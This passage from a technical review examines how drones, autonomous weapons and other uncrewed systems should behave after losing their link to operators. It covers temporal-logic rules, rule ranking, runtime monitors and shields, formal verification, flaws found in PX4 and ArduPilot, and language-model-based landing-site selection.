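- If a required condition fails, the weapon loses the permission immediately. It gets it back only after the evidence has stayed good for long enough, an independent source has confirmed it or an operator has given new input.
- Each permission is tied to the evidence behind it. If the target track or the software version changes, the old permission no longer counts.
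- Testers try to make the weapon regain permission too early, for example with interference that comes and goes.

The waiting period serves the same purpose as the one for a drone whose link keeps dropping out. Without it, an opponent could influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

Oktenli considers the objection that opponents would create a safe area for themselves by jamming constantly. Oktenli replies that leaving full permission in place doesn't defeat the jamming and only "converts uncertainty into permission". A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, observe, relay data or go to a designated area.

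This is a good answer to the worry that the weapon would become useless, but slow recovery has a drawback that the article doesn't fully address. An opponent could keep the weapon from ever regaining permission by interfering briefly but often, which might be easier than jamming continuously. A commander may see that as a serious weakness, though it is the better way for a weapon to fail from a humanitarian point of view. The proposal comes without test results, so it is unclear how much military effectiveness would be lost.

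The legal objection is that facts can change after approval. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When the link is down, a commander who learns that a school bus has entered the area cannot call the weapon back. The weapon would have to recognise the change itself, and judging whether harm is excessive is much harder than recognising a bus.

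This matters more the longer the approval lasts. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an approved area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 8% within 5 minutes of approval and more than 99% within 6 hours. Advance approval is therefore easier to justify for a short flight over an empty stretch of sea than for a long patrol near a town.

Some critics also object on humanitarian grounds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, no matter how well it is engineered or how carefully people reviewed its rules. They also worry that it would be unclear who was responsible. If a weapon kills civilians two hours after losing contact, the commander, the reviewers and the programmers could each blame someone else.

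Oktenli's proposal makes the limits on a weapon easier to inspect and test, and it would probably prevent some wrongful attacks. But it would let a weapon that has lost contact continue to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. Opponents of autonomous weapons would reject that part even if the sensors worked perfectly. A stricter rule would allow no new attacks after the link fails, but would let the weapon keep its other functions. Forces that expect to fight without communications would find it hard to accept.

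### Default actions and substitutes

The substitutes below assume that the machine still has the power and equipment to carry them out.

| Setting | Default action | What makes it unsafe | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship in a shipping lane | Stop | It drifts, and other ships may hit it | Follow the lane to its end, obeying the collision rules, and wait clear of traffic |
| Underwater vehicle beneath an ice shelf | Surface | Ice blocks the way up | Head for open water |
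| Uncrewed spacecraft entering orbit | Enter safe mode | It misses its only chance to reach orbit | Switch to backup equipment and finish the burn first |
| Crewed spacecraft | Shut down equipment and wait for Earth | The crew may depend on that equipment | Keep life-support functions running without outside help |
| Military drone under jamming | Return to base | An opponent chooses the moment and may find the crew | Go to a rally point away from the crew |
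| Weapon that has lost contact | Continue the attack within approved limits | Civilians may have arrived since approval | Start no new attack; keep only functions such as navigation and observation |

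## Writing the rules exactly, ranking them and checking them

An operator, a programmer and a tester can each read "return to base if the link is lost" differently. Writing the rule in temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about time, gives it a single meaning. Software can then check the rule against a flight log, a model of the aircraft or a command the autopilot is about to carry out.

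### The lost-link rule as a formula

In temporal logic, the rule might look like this:

> G ( (airborne ∧ H[0,τ] linkDown) → F[0,δ] returnMode )

Whenever the drone is airborne and the link has been down for the past τ seconds, return mode begins within the next δ seconds.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| airborne, linkDown, returnMode | Conditions that are either true or false at each moment |
| G | Always: what follows holds at every moment |
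| ∧ | And |
| H[0,τ] | What follows has been true throughout the past τ seconds |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
| F[0,δ] | What follows is true at some moment between now and δ seconds from now |
| τ (tau) | The decision time plus any holding period, for example 5 seconds |
| δ (delta) | The longest acceptable delay before return mode begins, for example 1 second |

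Many papers write □ instead of G and ◇ instead of F.

Suppose the link fails 100 seconds into a flight and stays down. With τ at 5 seconds and δ at 1 second, the left side becomes true at 105 seconds, so return mode must begin by 106. A drone that switches at 105.4 seconds passes, and one that switches at 107 fails. Without the deadline δ, F would only mean "eventually", and no unfinished flight could break the rule, because the drone might still enter return mode later.

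The formula fixes the timing but little else. A drone could satisfy it and still behave badly:

- It could switch to return mode for an instant once a second and carry on with its mission the rest of the time.
- If its link worked for a tenth of a second every four seconds, the link would never be down for 5 seconds in a row, and the rule would never apply.
- It could be in return mode without getting any closer to home, like the police drone that drifted over Poole.
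- It could fly home when nothing was wrong, because the formula requires nothing while the link works.

The formula also forbids something sensible. If the drone loses its link and then runs short of energy, it may be safest to land in an empty field. But it would spend the descent airborne, without a link and out of return mode, which breaks the rule. A better version allows for this:

> G ( (airborne ∧ H[0,τ] linkDown) → F[0,δ] ( returnMode U (landed ∨ linkUp ∨ lowEnergy) ) )

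The symbol ∨ means "or" and U means "until", so the drone must stay in return mode until it has landed, the link is back or its energy is low, and one of these must eventually happen. This rules out the brief switches into return mode and leaves the low-energy case to a separate landing rule. The formula still leaves out the home point, the path and the wind.

Even with more rules, a machine may satisfy all of them without doing its job. *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020) uses the example of a drone that photographs an area. The drone may land only after photographing every location or receiving a critical battery alert. It must land immediately after such an alert, and it must always eventually land. Software can generate a controller automatically from rules like these. Under one assumption about the drone's surroundings, it produced controllers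 that satisfied the rules by taking off, hovering until the battery was drained and then landing, without photographing the area.

### Requirements that need a richer logic

In *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NASA researchers Muñoz, Narkawicz and Dutle (2018) argue that the logics engineers often use for safety-critical systems are too weak for uncrewed aircraft. Software can automatically check statements written in these logics, but the logics cannot express complex requirements, such as those that involve the physical environment. The researchers recommend more expressive languages, such as higher-order logic.

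For example, an operator might want a drone always to have enough energy to get home in any wind of up to 10 metres per second. Wind varies with time and place, so there are infinitely many possible wind patterns. In higher-order logic, an engineer can write one requirement that covers them all. With the formulas above, the engineer would have to replace that requirement with a true-or-false condition such as "enoughEnergy", and the calculation behind the condition would go unchecked.

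Software can check a formula in a restricted logic without human help, but proofs in higher-order logic usually need an expert to guide them step by step. For lost-link rules, it seems sensible to use both, with temporal logic covering the switches between modes and a richer logic covering the distances and energy on which those switches depend.

### When two rules fire together

Exact rules can still contradict each other. If a drone loses its link and also has another fault, one rule might require it to return to base and another to land immediately, so its software needs a way to choose between them.

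When two failures call for different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one, using a fixed order in which landing ranks above returning. In its documentation's example, a drone is set to return if it loses contact with its hand-held controller and to land if it loses contact with its ground station, so it lands if it loses both.

That would be the wrong choice over a crowd. Suppose the crowd has one person per square metre and the drone's propellers cover one square metre. On average, one person would be directly under the drone when it lands. Suppose flying home instead takes 200 seconds and the drone goes out of control once every 10,000 flight hours on average. The chance of a crash on the way would then be about 1 in 180,000.

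PX4's order makes more sense for faults in the drone itself. Landing usually needs less working equipment than returning, so landing may be the best option for a drone with two serious faults. But losing a second link doesn't damage the drone's navigation, so switching from Return to Land has no benefit. An operator can avoid this switch by choosing the same action for both links.

A fixed order also lets the operator work out the result before take-off. PX4 provides a simulation for trying out combinations of failures. A rule that accounted for the crowd would be safer in this example, but the drone would need a reliable way to detect the crowd.

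### Strict priority

Engineers can also rank aims and compare the likely outcomes of each action. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, a method that the company nuTonomy used on its driverless cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for an outcome that doesn't break it.

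Under a strict ranking, the software compares two outcomes on the most important rule first. If the scores differ, it chooses the outcome with the lower score and ignores the remaining rules. If the scores are equal, it moves on to the next rule.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two conflicting rules from Singapore's driving handbooks. Drivers should leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and they must not cross a solid double white line. If a badly parked car blocks most of the lane, a driverless car may have to break one of these rules to get past. If the gap rule ranks higher, the driverless car would cross the line. But it could also wait behind the parked car, which breaks neither rule. If "make progress" comes last in a strict ranking, the driverless car will always wait, however long the parked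 car stays there.

As Censi and colleagues define it, a rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. An outcome counts as better only if, for each rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. This avoids inventing a ranking that nobody can justify, but in some pairs neither outcome counts as better, so the software needs another way to choose.

A strict ranking can also let a tiny difference in risk determine the choice. Suppose the drone carrying a defibrillator loses its link halfway to the patient. Its operator has ranked four aims: avoid injuring bystanders, stay out of closed airspace, preserve the drone and complete the delivery. The drone has two options.

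| Aim, in order of priority | Ditch in a lake | Continue to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid injuring bystanders | 1 in 100,000 chance of injury | 2 in 100,000 chance of injury |
| Stay out of closed airspace | Broken: the lake is in a closed area | Met |
| Preserve the drone | Broken | Met |
| Complete the delivery | Broken | Met |

The drone ditches in the lake because a difference of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of injury overrides all three lower aims. If the delivery had a 1 in 100 chance of saving the patient, the drone would give up that chance to avoid a risk of injury 1,000 times smaller. The difference may not be real, because an error in the failure rate or the population map could easily exceed it.

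Counting the patient's life under the first aim would fix this example. A more general remedy is to set a threshold below which the software treats the risk as acceptable:

> score = risk − threshold, or zero if the risk is below the threshold

With a threshold of 5 in 100,000, both options score zero on injuries. The software then compares them on the next aim, and the drone continues to the patient. If every option exceeds the threshold, the software still chooses the one with the lowest risk.

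If the software ignores small differences in risk between options, its ranking can become circular. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 for ditching, 2 for returning and 3 for continuing, and the software ignores any difference below 1.5. Returning then beats ditching because it saves the drone, and continuing beats returning because it completes the delivery. But ditching beats continuing, because the difference of 2 is too large to ignore. A fixed threshold avoids this because each option's score doesn't depend on the alternatives.

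The threshold has to suit the whole fleet. If a company's fleet loses contact 20,000 times a year and the threshold allows a 5 in 100,000 risk of injury per response, the company could expect up to one injury a year while staying within the limit.

Another approach is to relax conflicting rules instead of dropping one of them. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) describes a surveillance drone with a second drone chasing it. One safety function keeps it more than 10 metres from the chaser. Another gives it one second to move back whenever it comes within 20 metres of the boundary of its area. If the drone is 12 metres from the boundary and the chaser is 12 metres away on the drone's other side, there isn't enough room to satisfy both rules. A strict ranking would enforce one rule and override the other, while weakening reduces the required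 distances, though never to less than 2 metres. This works for rules about distances, but it's hard to see how it would work for a choice between actions, such as returning or landing.

### NASA's "Moral Compass"

NASA worked with the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Defense to develop a system for ranking an aircraft's rules, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). It combines several runtime monitors, simple programs that each watch for a danger and can take over from the main controller. According to NASA, its earlier work on small drones included ground-collision avoidance, geofencing and forced landings.

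If two monitors need to steer the aircraft in different directions, a component called the Moral Compass selects which one takes control. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* reports that the component assesses the likelihood of safety, then switches control to the highest-priority task. NASA lists flying an uncrewed aircraft without a link to its operator as one possible future use.

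The system grew out of automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighter jets, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16s in 2014 and 2015. NASA credits that earlier system with saving nine lives. This is good evidence that a monitor can work when the danger is clear and the response is simple, but much weaker evidence that a program choosing between several monitors can work.

The team tested EVAA largely in simulators. *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* (Norris and Warwick) describes final simulator tests and plans to fly the software on two drones. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) explains that the team switched from flight tests to simulators in different places because of the Covid-19 lockdown.

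### Monitors and shields

A runtime monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit, while there is still time to prevent it. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, includes a battery monitor for drones. The monitor allows for the worst the main controller could do before a safe controller takes over:

> hand over if: charge left − most the drone could use in two checking intervals < charge needed to land

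Suppose the survey drone's monitor checks the battery every 10 seconds, and the drone can draw at most 900 watts. The drone could then use up to 5 watt-hours in the next 20 seconds. Landing from 100 metres takes about 6 watt-hours, so the monitor must hand over when the charge falls below 11 watt-hours. This should keep the battery from running out in the air. A separate rule is needed to keep the drone from landing on somebody.

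The monitor needs only a correct upper limit on how much energy the drone can use. It needs no information about the workings of the main controller, which might be an untested machine-learning system.

A shield is a runtime monitor that replaces individual commands and returns control as soon as possible. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, designed one for a surveillance drone that moves between 15 waypoints. A human operator and planning software choose the next waypoint, and the shield checks it before the autopilot receives it. The drone has six rules:

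1. Fly only between directly connected waypoints.
2. Do not stay where communication is unreliable.
3. Leave a restricted zone within two steps.
4. Visit places on a possible adversary's path no more than once in any three steps.
5. If a ground sensor reports a possible target, visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. Once the battery is low, reach the landing site within ten steps.

Before the flight, software works out every situation from which the drone can still obey all the rules, whatever the sensors report next. During the flight, the shield lets through any command that keeps the drone in one of these situations and replaces any that doesn't.

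For the battery rule, suppose the battery runs low when the drone is four steps from the landing site and has ten steps left to reach it. If the planner keeps ordering the drone to wait, the shield allows six steps of waiting, then overrides the next order and sends the drone to the site, because it needs all four remaining steps to get there. If the planner instead orders the drone directly away from the site, the shield allows three steps, which leave the drone seven steps away with seven steps left.

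Waiting until the last possible step minimises interference but leaves no margin for a headwind. An engineer could reduce the limit from ten steps to six, or base it on the remaining energy instead of steps.

Returning control to the planner can also be difficult. In one example from Humphrey and colleagues, the planner orders the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside a restricted zone. The shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead, but the planner continues as if the drone were still at 12. The planner then orders a move to waypoint 13, which the drone cannot reach directly from 15, so the shield sends it through waypoint 14. The drone could stay a step behind the planner indefinitely.

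An earlier type of shield had to guarantee to return control within a fixed number of steps, which is impossible here. Humphrey and colleagues' "admissible" shield returns control within the smallest guaranteed number of steps where a guarantee exists. Where no guarantee exists, it takes the route that could let the drone catch up soonest, depending on the planner's later commands, such as an order to wait at waypoint 13.

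A shield is useful after the link is lost only if it runs on board. It must also detect which commands are still arriving, because a drone following an old plan may need correction as much as one following a new order.

The calculation before the flight takes much longer as rules and waypoints are added. Computing a shield for the first rule alone took 12 seconds on a laptop-class processor. Adding the battery rule raised this to 690 seconds, because the software had to track how many steps remained from each waypoint. With 31 waypoints, the first rule alone took 122 seconds. None of the reported timings covers all six rules together. A faster computer would help, but in the worst case the calculation time grows exponentially with the number of situations in the rules.

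### A formally verified contingency policy

Engineers can also check a policy before building it. *Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Usach, Vila and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that responds to a lost link, loss of satellite positioning, loss of control, nearby traffic and boundary violations.

Two programs divide the decisions. The Safety Monitor detects the problem and decides whether the drone can try to recover or must end the flight, for example by opening a parachute. If recovery is possible, the Contingency Manager chooses an action such as landing or climbing to regain the signal. The Safety Monitor runs in a separate part of the computer, so a software fault in the Contingency Manager should not stop it from ending the flight. Only the Safety Monitor and the flight termination system then need the most demanding level of software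 checks.

The Safety Monitor can be in seven states: normal flight, one state for each of the five problems, and flight termination. Usach and colleagues wrote down the properties it should have and checked them with NuSMV, a model checker, which examines every state the model can reach, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. A computer can easily check all 77 combinations of the seven states and eleven possible events, but a person might miss one.

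The notation adds three symbols to those above. A means "in every possible future", E means "in at least one possible future", and X means "in the next state".

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG (hardEvent → AX flightTermination) | After a severe event, the next state is always flight termination |
| AG (recovering ∧ recoveryEvent → AX normal) | If the drone recovers from a problem, it goes back to normal flight |
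| AG EF flightTermination | From any state, the drone can still reach flight termination |
| AG (flightTermination → ¬EF ¬flightTermination) | Once the drone enters flight termination, it never leaves (¬ means "not") |

They also checked properties of the Contingency Manager, such as that it never returns the drone to manual control while the link is down and never chooses a normal landing after the drone loses satellite positioning. All the properties held.

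This result shows that the model satisfies the listed properties, but the policy could still be bad. After a lost link, the drone flies to a landing site or an area where it can climb to regain the signal, whichever is closer. If any second problem occurs on the way, it ends the flight immediately. A traffic alert that a small turn could resolve would therefore bring the drone down. If such alerts occurred once every 50 flight hours and a flight without a link lasted 30 minutes, the policy would deliberately end 1 in 100 of these flights. The model checker would not detect this problem, because none of the listed properties forbids ending a flight needlessly.

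Usach and colleagues say that the policy is only for demonstration. They chose it partly because they thought handling several problems at once was impractical in most cases. They also assumed perfect detection, so the model has no false alarms or missed failures. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that such a proof applies to the model, not the actual system. A programmer could still make a mistake when turning the model into code.

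### Flaws in real autopilots

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, searched for such mistakes in the code of PX4 and ArduPilot. Earlier software could test autopilots against rules in temporal logic, but experts first had to write the rules. Liang and colleagues used language models to work out what the code should do and where it might do something else. Their system, Impossible Mission Finder, works in four steps:

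1. Conventional analysis software traces how each command, such as "set home position", affects the rest of the code.
2. A language model reads the relevant code and proposes possible flaws.
3. A second program uses the model to write a test for each flaw and runs it in a flight simulator.
4. Another language model reads the flight log and decides whether the predicted flaw occurred.

The tracing step matters because an autopilot has a lot of code, and a flaw may involve distant parts of it. In a small preliminary test, GPT-5.4 found a known flaw in all three attempts when the researchers gave it only the relevant code. When they provided the full files, GPT-5.4 and the three other models all missed it.

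| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the language model proposed | 428 |
| After removing those that depend on particular hardware | 193 |
| After simulation and log analysis | 147 |
| After two experts checked the results | 107 |
| After merging duplicates | 105 |

The experts rejected 40 of the 147 reports as false alarms. The system probably missed some real flaws too. In a separate test, the log-reading model recognised only 19 of 25 confirmed flaws, so some of the 46 candidates it discarded in the main study may have been real.

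The 105 flaws fall into four categories.

| Category | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled commands | 57 | PX4 accepts a circular fence with a negative radius |
| Departures from MAVLink, the protocol that connects drones and ground stations | 11 | PX4 also treats a setting for leaving a waiting circle as a compass direction |
| Inconsistent internal information | 29 | After a change in home altitude, PX4 may not recognise that the drone has reached a waypoint |
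| Safeguards that do not apply when they should | 8 | Some commands skip the geofence check |

One flaw in the third category shows why a rule should not rely only on the name of a flight mode. When an operator pauses a mission, PX4 can switch to Hold while the drone keeps flying to its next waypoint. A monitor that checked only the mode would wrongly report that the drone was holding, so the monitor should also check that the drone has stopped.

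**A return into a no-fly zone.** An operator can change the home point during a flight. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 does not consistently check whether the new point lies inside a no-fly zone. If the drone later returns home, it can fly into the zone. The mistake may go unnoticed until the link fails, when the operator can no longer correct it. The drone would still satisfy the formula at the start of this section, because return mode would begin on time. According to its documentation, PX4 also doesn't check rally points against the geofence.

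When an operator uploads a mission, PX4 checks it against the geofence. In the simulated case, the operator then uploaded a new no-fly zone across the planned route, perhaps because of a temporary hazard. PX4 accepted the zone but did not recheck the mission, and the drone flew into the zone. According to PX4's current documentation, uploading a new geofence plan triggers a fresh check, but changing certain geofence settings does not trigger one for a mission in progress. The developers may have fixed the flaw since the test, or the check may sometimes fail, since Liang and colleagues describe it as unreliable rather than absent.

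If a drone enters a no-fly zone, PX4 tries to push it back out. In a narrow corridor between two zones, this can push the drone into the other zone, which triggers a push back. The drone can keep moving back and forth until an operator takes over. If the link is lost, no operator can take over, so the drone might continue until its battery runs low.

Ranking does not solve this problem, because both zones have the same priority and each push is reasonable by itself. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a similar interaction in a driverless car. Its safety system slowed it down whenever it strayed towards an obstacle on a sharp turn. At low speed, another function limited how quickly the car could steer, so it could not complete the turn and got stuck in the junction.

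One remedy for the drone is to count its escapes and, after the second, have it hold position or land in the corridor. Another is to keep it out of narrow corridors. The development version of PX4 lets the operator set a fixed margin around each no-fly zone and rejects any mission that enters it. With a margin of 20 metres, PX4 would reject any route through a corridor less than 40 metres wide. But wind could still push a drone into a narrow corridor, and the software doesn't check whether the operator has chosen a sensible margin.

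### What simulation cannot show

Liang and colleagues set aside 235 of their 428 candidates because testing them required particular hardware, such as a camera mount or a winch. The simulator could show that the autopilot had accepted a command, but not whether the equipment had carried it out. Their search also excluded sensor drivers, low-level stabilisation software and fake satellite signals. Yet the failed returns in Poole and Wallsend both involved equipment faults.

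The study also doesn't show how often the flaws cause trouble. A simulated flight into a no-fly zone shows that such a flight can happen after a certain sequence of commands. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often operators move the home point or add a zone during a flight, and how often the link then fails.

A flight test can fill some of these gaps. A crew can fly the drone over empty ground with its real radio, battery and sensors, switch off the ground station, and see whether the drone comes home. But they can repeat the test only a limited number of times, and they would be unwise to try the most dangerous combinations of failures outside a simulator.

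## Fixed rules or judgement on board

Suppose the survey drone loses its link over the fields, 3 km from base. The air is still and the drone has 30 watt-hours available, so it can easily get home. But since take-off, 200 people have gathered around the landing spot to watch. The crew can see the danger but cannot send the drone a warning.

A standard return-to-base rule would land the drone in the crowd because it doesn't check the landing spot. Software that detected the crowd might land the drone in a field instead, but it might also mistake a pond for a lawn, and nobody could correct it.

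### The case for each side

A fixed rule is predictable and easy to test, and if something goes wrong, it is clear who chose it.

The weakness of fixed rules is that somebody has to think of each case beforehand. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue that hand-written recovery rules can never cover everything that might happen. They also point out that many automatic recovery methods steer towards a target chosen in advance and don't reconsider it if it becomes unsafe.

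An operator who had thought of the crowd could write a rule such as "if the camera detects people within 30 metres of the landing spot, go to the rally point". Detecting people is much simpler than reasoning about a scene, so the crowd alone is not a convincing argument for judgement on board. Combinations that nobody has listed are a better argument. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person on a ladder. A robot can safely pass a person or a ladder, but if it bumps a ladder with someone on it, that person may fall.

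On the other side, *Assured autonomy* argues that generative models learn to produce plausible outputs, and a plausible action can still break a physical limit. Instructing a model to respect a limit doesn't enforce it. The paper concludes that more autonomy requires more fixed structure around it. It also quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who takes a stricter view: "GenAI is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems."

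*ARC* cites a Google DeepMind benchmark in which every leading model broke at least 30% of the safety limits for a particular robot body. Those models, including GPT-5, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Small models that fit on a robot also scored lower than large ones on remote servers, a result that matters more when a robot loses its link.

How often the drone relies on the model also matters. Suppose the base is unsafe after one lost link in 1,000, and the model picks a dangerous site 5% of the time. Over 1,000 lost links, the drone would make one dangerous landing if it always returned to base and 50 if it always let the model choose. Now suppose it uses the model only when a detector reports people at the base. If the detector never misses people who are there but gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the model would choose about 11 times, leading to about 0.5 dangerous landings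 on average. These figures are invented, but they show why a model that handles rare cases well could still do harm if it handled every case.

### How a model chooses a landing site

Most landing software looks for flat ground, but Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site Selection* that a flat lawn may be full of people. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can account for them.

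Ortiz and colleagues use such a model for only part of the task:

1. Conventional software estimates depth from the camera image and finds flat surfaces.
2. The model receives pictures of up to five of them and ranks them by flatness and visible hazards.
3. Conventional software flies the drone to the best one.
4. The model checks a close-up picture, in case somebody has walked onto the site.
5. A conventional controller lands the drone.

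The test used a simulated city, where three sizes of GPT-5 stood in for models on the drone, on nearby equipment such as a ground station, and in the cloud. A drone that loses its link may have only the smallest model, the one on board. A real drone would also need a model its operator can install on board, which rules out GPT-5.

For the survey drone, this method would probably find a bare patch in the fields and land there, far from the crowd. A fixed rule to land at once when over farmland would achieve the same good result.

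Hua and colleagues' system chooses sites by combining satellite or aerial images with map data about nearby places, the time of day, the weather and known events. A school playground, for example, might be suitable at midnight but not at ten on a weekday morning. They tested the system on 200 questions, each with four possible sites. An answer counted as right only if the system called the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable.

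| Method | Potsdam, right / wrong | Nanjing, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Images and map data | 68% / 11% | 67% / 8% |
| Images without map data | 40% / 28% | 44% / 27% |
| Random choice | 11% / 33% | 11% / 33% |

Map data clearly helped. Most wrong answers involved details of time or context, such as a note that at 5 a.m. a square was empty. Hua and colleagues report that the error rate falls to 5% without 80 such difficult cases. But those cases make up 40% of the test, and handling context is the main reason to use a language model.

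An older satellite image would not show the crowd at the survey drone's base. If nobody had told the system about the crowd before the link failed, the system could rate the base as an empty, flat field.

### Reasoning in advance or on request

A large model can take several seconds to answer, which is a long delay for a drone in flight. FORTRESS, which Ganai and colleagues built, therefore runs its slow models during normal flight. Engineers describe fallbacks in general terms, such as "empty flat roofs". A vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to find matching places in the camera image, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

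The system then turns each danger into a numerical test. An embedding model converts phrases into vectors, so that phrases with similar meanings point in similar directions:

> distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between two vectors

A place counts as unsafe if the distance between its description and a danger phrase is below a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using descriptions of places where the robot has operated safely. With 1,000 of these, they might choose a threshold so that 990 are at least that far from the danger phrase. Each danger phrase would then wrongly rule out about 1% of safe places, and ten phrases together would rule out at most about 10%.

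Once a fallback starts, this test takes about 0.01 seconds and planning a path takes 1.3 seconds. In a simulated city where some roofs held people, fire engines or traffic cones, FORTRESS planned a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time.

The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* groups FORTRESS with AESOP, an earlier method in which a language model selects a fallback strategy. When Ganai and colleagues adapted AESOP for comparison, the adapted version planned routes to unsafe places, including a rooftop party. Another method avoided every detected object and often found no route.

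The results depend heavily on the embedding model. In tests with a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of unsafe scenes and accepted 98% of safe ones. With a different embedding model, it recognised only 51% of the unsafe scenes. A slower reasoning model that judged each scene directly recognised 95%, but rejected 20% of the safe ones and took about 3 seconds per answer. An operator would need to test the exact combination of models on the drone and check whether the embedding model runs without a network.

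FORTRESS could have stored several bare patches in the fields as landing sites before the survey drone lost its link. If the drone headed for base instead, FORTRESS would probably recognise the people there and choose another site. But in the simulation, the drone kept only 4 metres away from hazards, and the operator would need to set a much larger distance for a crowd.

Another option is for a drone to query a remote model only when its own software gets stuck. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design for this. Software on the drone's side handles normal flight and calculates a score from 18 quantities, including progress, obstacle risk and battery charge. The score estimates whether querying the model would help more over the next five steps than carrying on. The software queries the model if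 the score reaches 0.997, or if the drone is blocked and making no progress. It doesn't send a query if it has used up its allowance, sent one too recently, or if the drone has almost reached its goal.

The model may choose only from a fixed list of recovery skills, such as holding safely or repairing the route. Local software checks the choice before the drone acts on it.

Park and colleagues compared five policies in eight simulated scenarios, with ten runs of each. The four easy scenarios included an empty space and a dead end that the drone could escape by itself. The hard ones had several obstacles or more difficult dead ends. A run succeeded if the drone finished within 1 metre of its goal without a collision, an altitude violation or a failure of the remote service.

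| When the drone asks the model | Successes in 40 easy runs | Successes in 40 hard runs | Calls per hard run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Once | 39 | 30 | 1.0 |
| At regular intervals | 34 | 25 | 3.0 |
| Under hand-written conditions | 37 | 39 | 1.2 |
| Under the trained score | 40 | 38 | 1.0 |

Calling the model helped a great deal in the hard scenarios. Hand-written conditions for when to call it worked about as well as the trained score, so a fixed rule can determine when to use judgement. Calling the model more often did not help, partly because each call could fail. With calls at regular intervals, failures of the remote service could account for up to 9 of the 15 unsuccessful runs in the hard scenarios.

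In a physical test, a tiny quadcopter in a blocked passage reached its goal in all ten trials with the model and in none without it. However, the mission software, which was meant to act locally, ran on a laptop, so a radio failure would have cut the drone off from both the software and the model.

This design would not help the survey drone after it lost its link. The drone couldn't reach the model, and Park and colleagues deliberately leave returning, landing and emergencies to the local software. The drone would fly home and land in the crowd unless that software had its own check for people.

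### Hard limits around a model

Other designs let a model reason more freely but restrict what the machine may do with the result. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, use a language model to interpret clues in a search for a missing person. Such a model can give inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked it twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, the output was yes once and no once.

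The drones therefore have hard limits, including a minimum height, a maximum distance from home, geofences and a battery reserve. They may not cross these limits, whatever reason the model generates.

Inside the envelope, whether a drone can change its plan without human approval depends on how much higher one search strategy's probability is than the others'. Suppose searching the surrounding region has a probability of 65%, searching waterways has 12%, and three other strategies share the rest. A drone then finds the missing child's hat in a lake. In the paper's example, a clue this strong multiplies the probability of the strategy it supports by 1.8, and the software rescales all five to total 100%. Waterways rises to about 20% and the region falls to 59%. The region search is still far more probable, so the drone needs approval to switch. If four strategies had almost equal probabilities,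 the drone could switch between them by itself and notify the operator.

Other guardrails compare an action's drawbacks with its likely benefit, and use separate language-model advisers to check for safety, ethical and legal problems. If their assessments differ, a person decides.

In a simulated search for a lost girl, the operator approved switching the search to waterways, and the drones found her by the lake. This shows that the system's parts can work together, but it is weak evidence that the guardrails prevent bad decisions. The team set many of the probabilities by hand and left comparisons with conventional search methods to future work.

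Much of this system would stop working if the link were lost. The drone could not ask for approval, and in the planned version it could not reach the language model, which runs at the ground station. The model was also slow in the simulation, taking 30 to 45 seconds per stage, so its five reasoning stages would take two and a half to almost four minutes. The envelope would still work if it ran on board, but none of the limits listed above concerns people at the landing site. Unless the operator added such a limit, the survey drone could land in the crowd without breaking any of them.

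*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate governance layer between the planning software and the robot's controls. Before each action, the layer checks whether the robot has permission, then allows, modifies or blocks the action, or refers it to a person. During the action, a runtime monitor watches for violations. If something goes wrong, the layer selects a recovery. It also logs every decision.

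They tested the layer on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 trials per method. The middle column covers their versions of two earlier designs, AutoRT and RoboGuard.

| Result | Static rules | Checks before acting only | Full governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 59.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
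| Successful recoveries | 46.0% | 32.0–38.3% | 90.7% |

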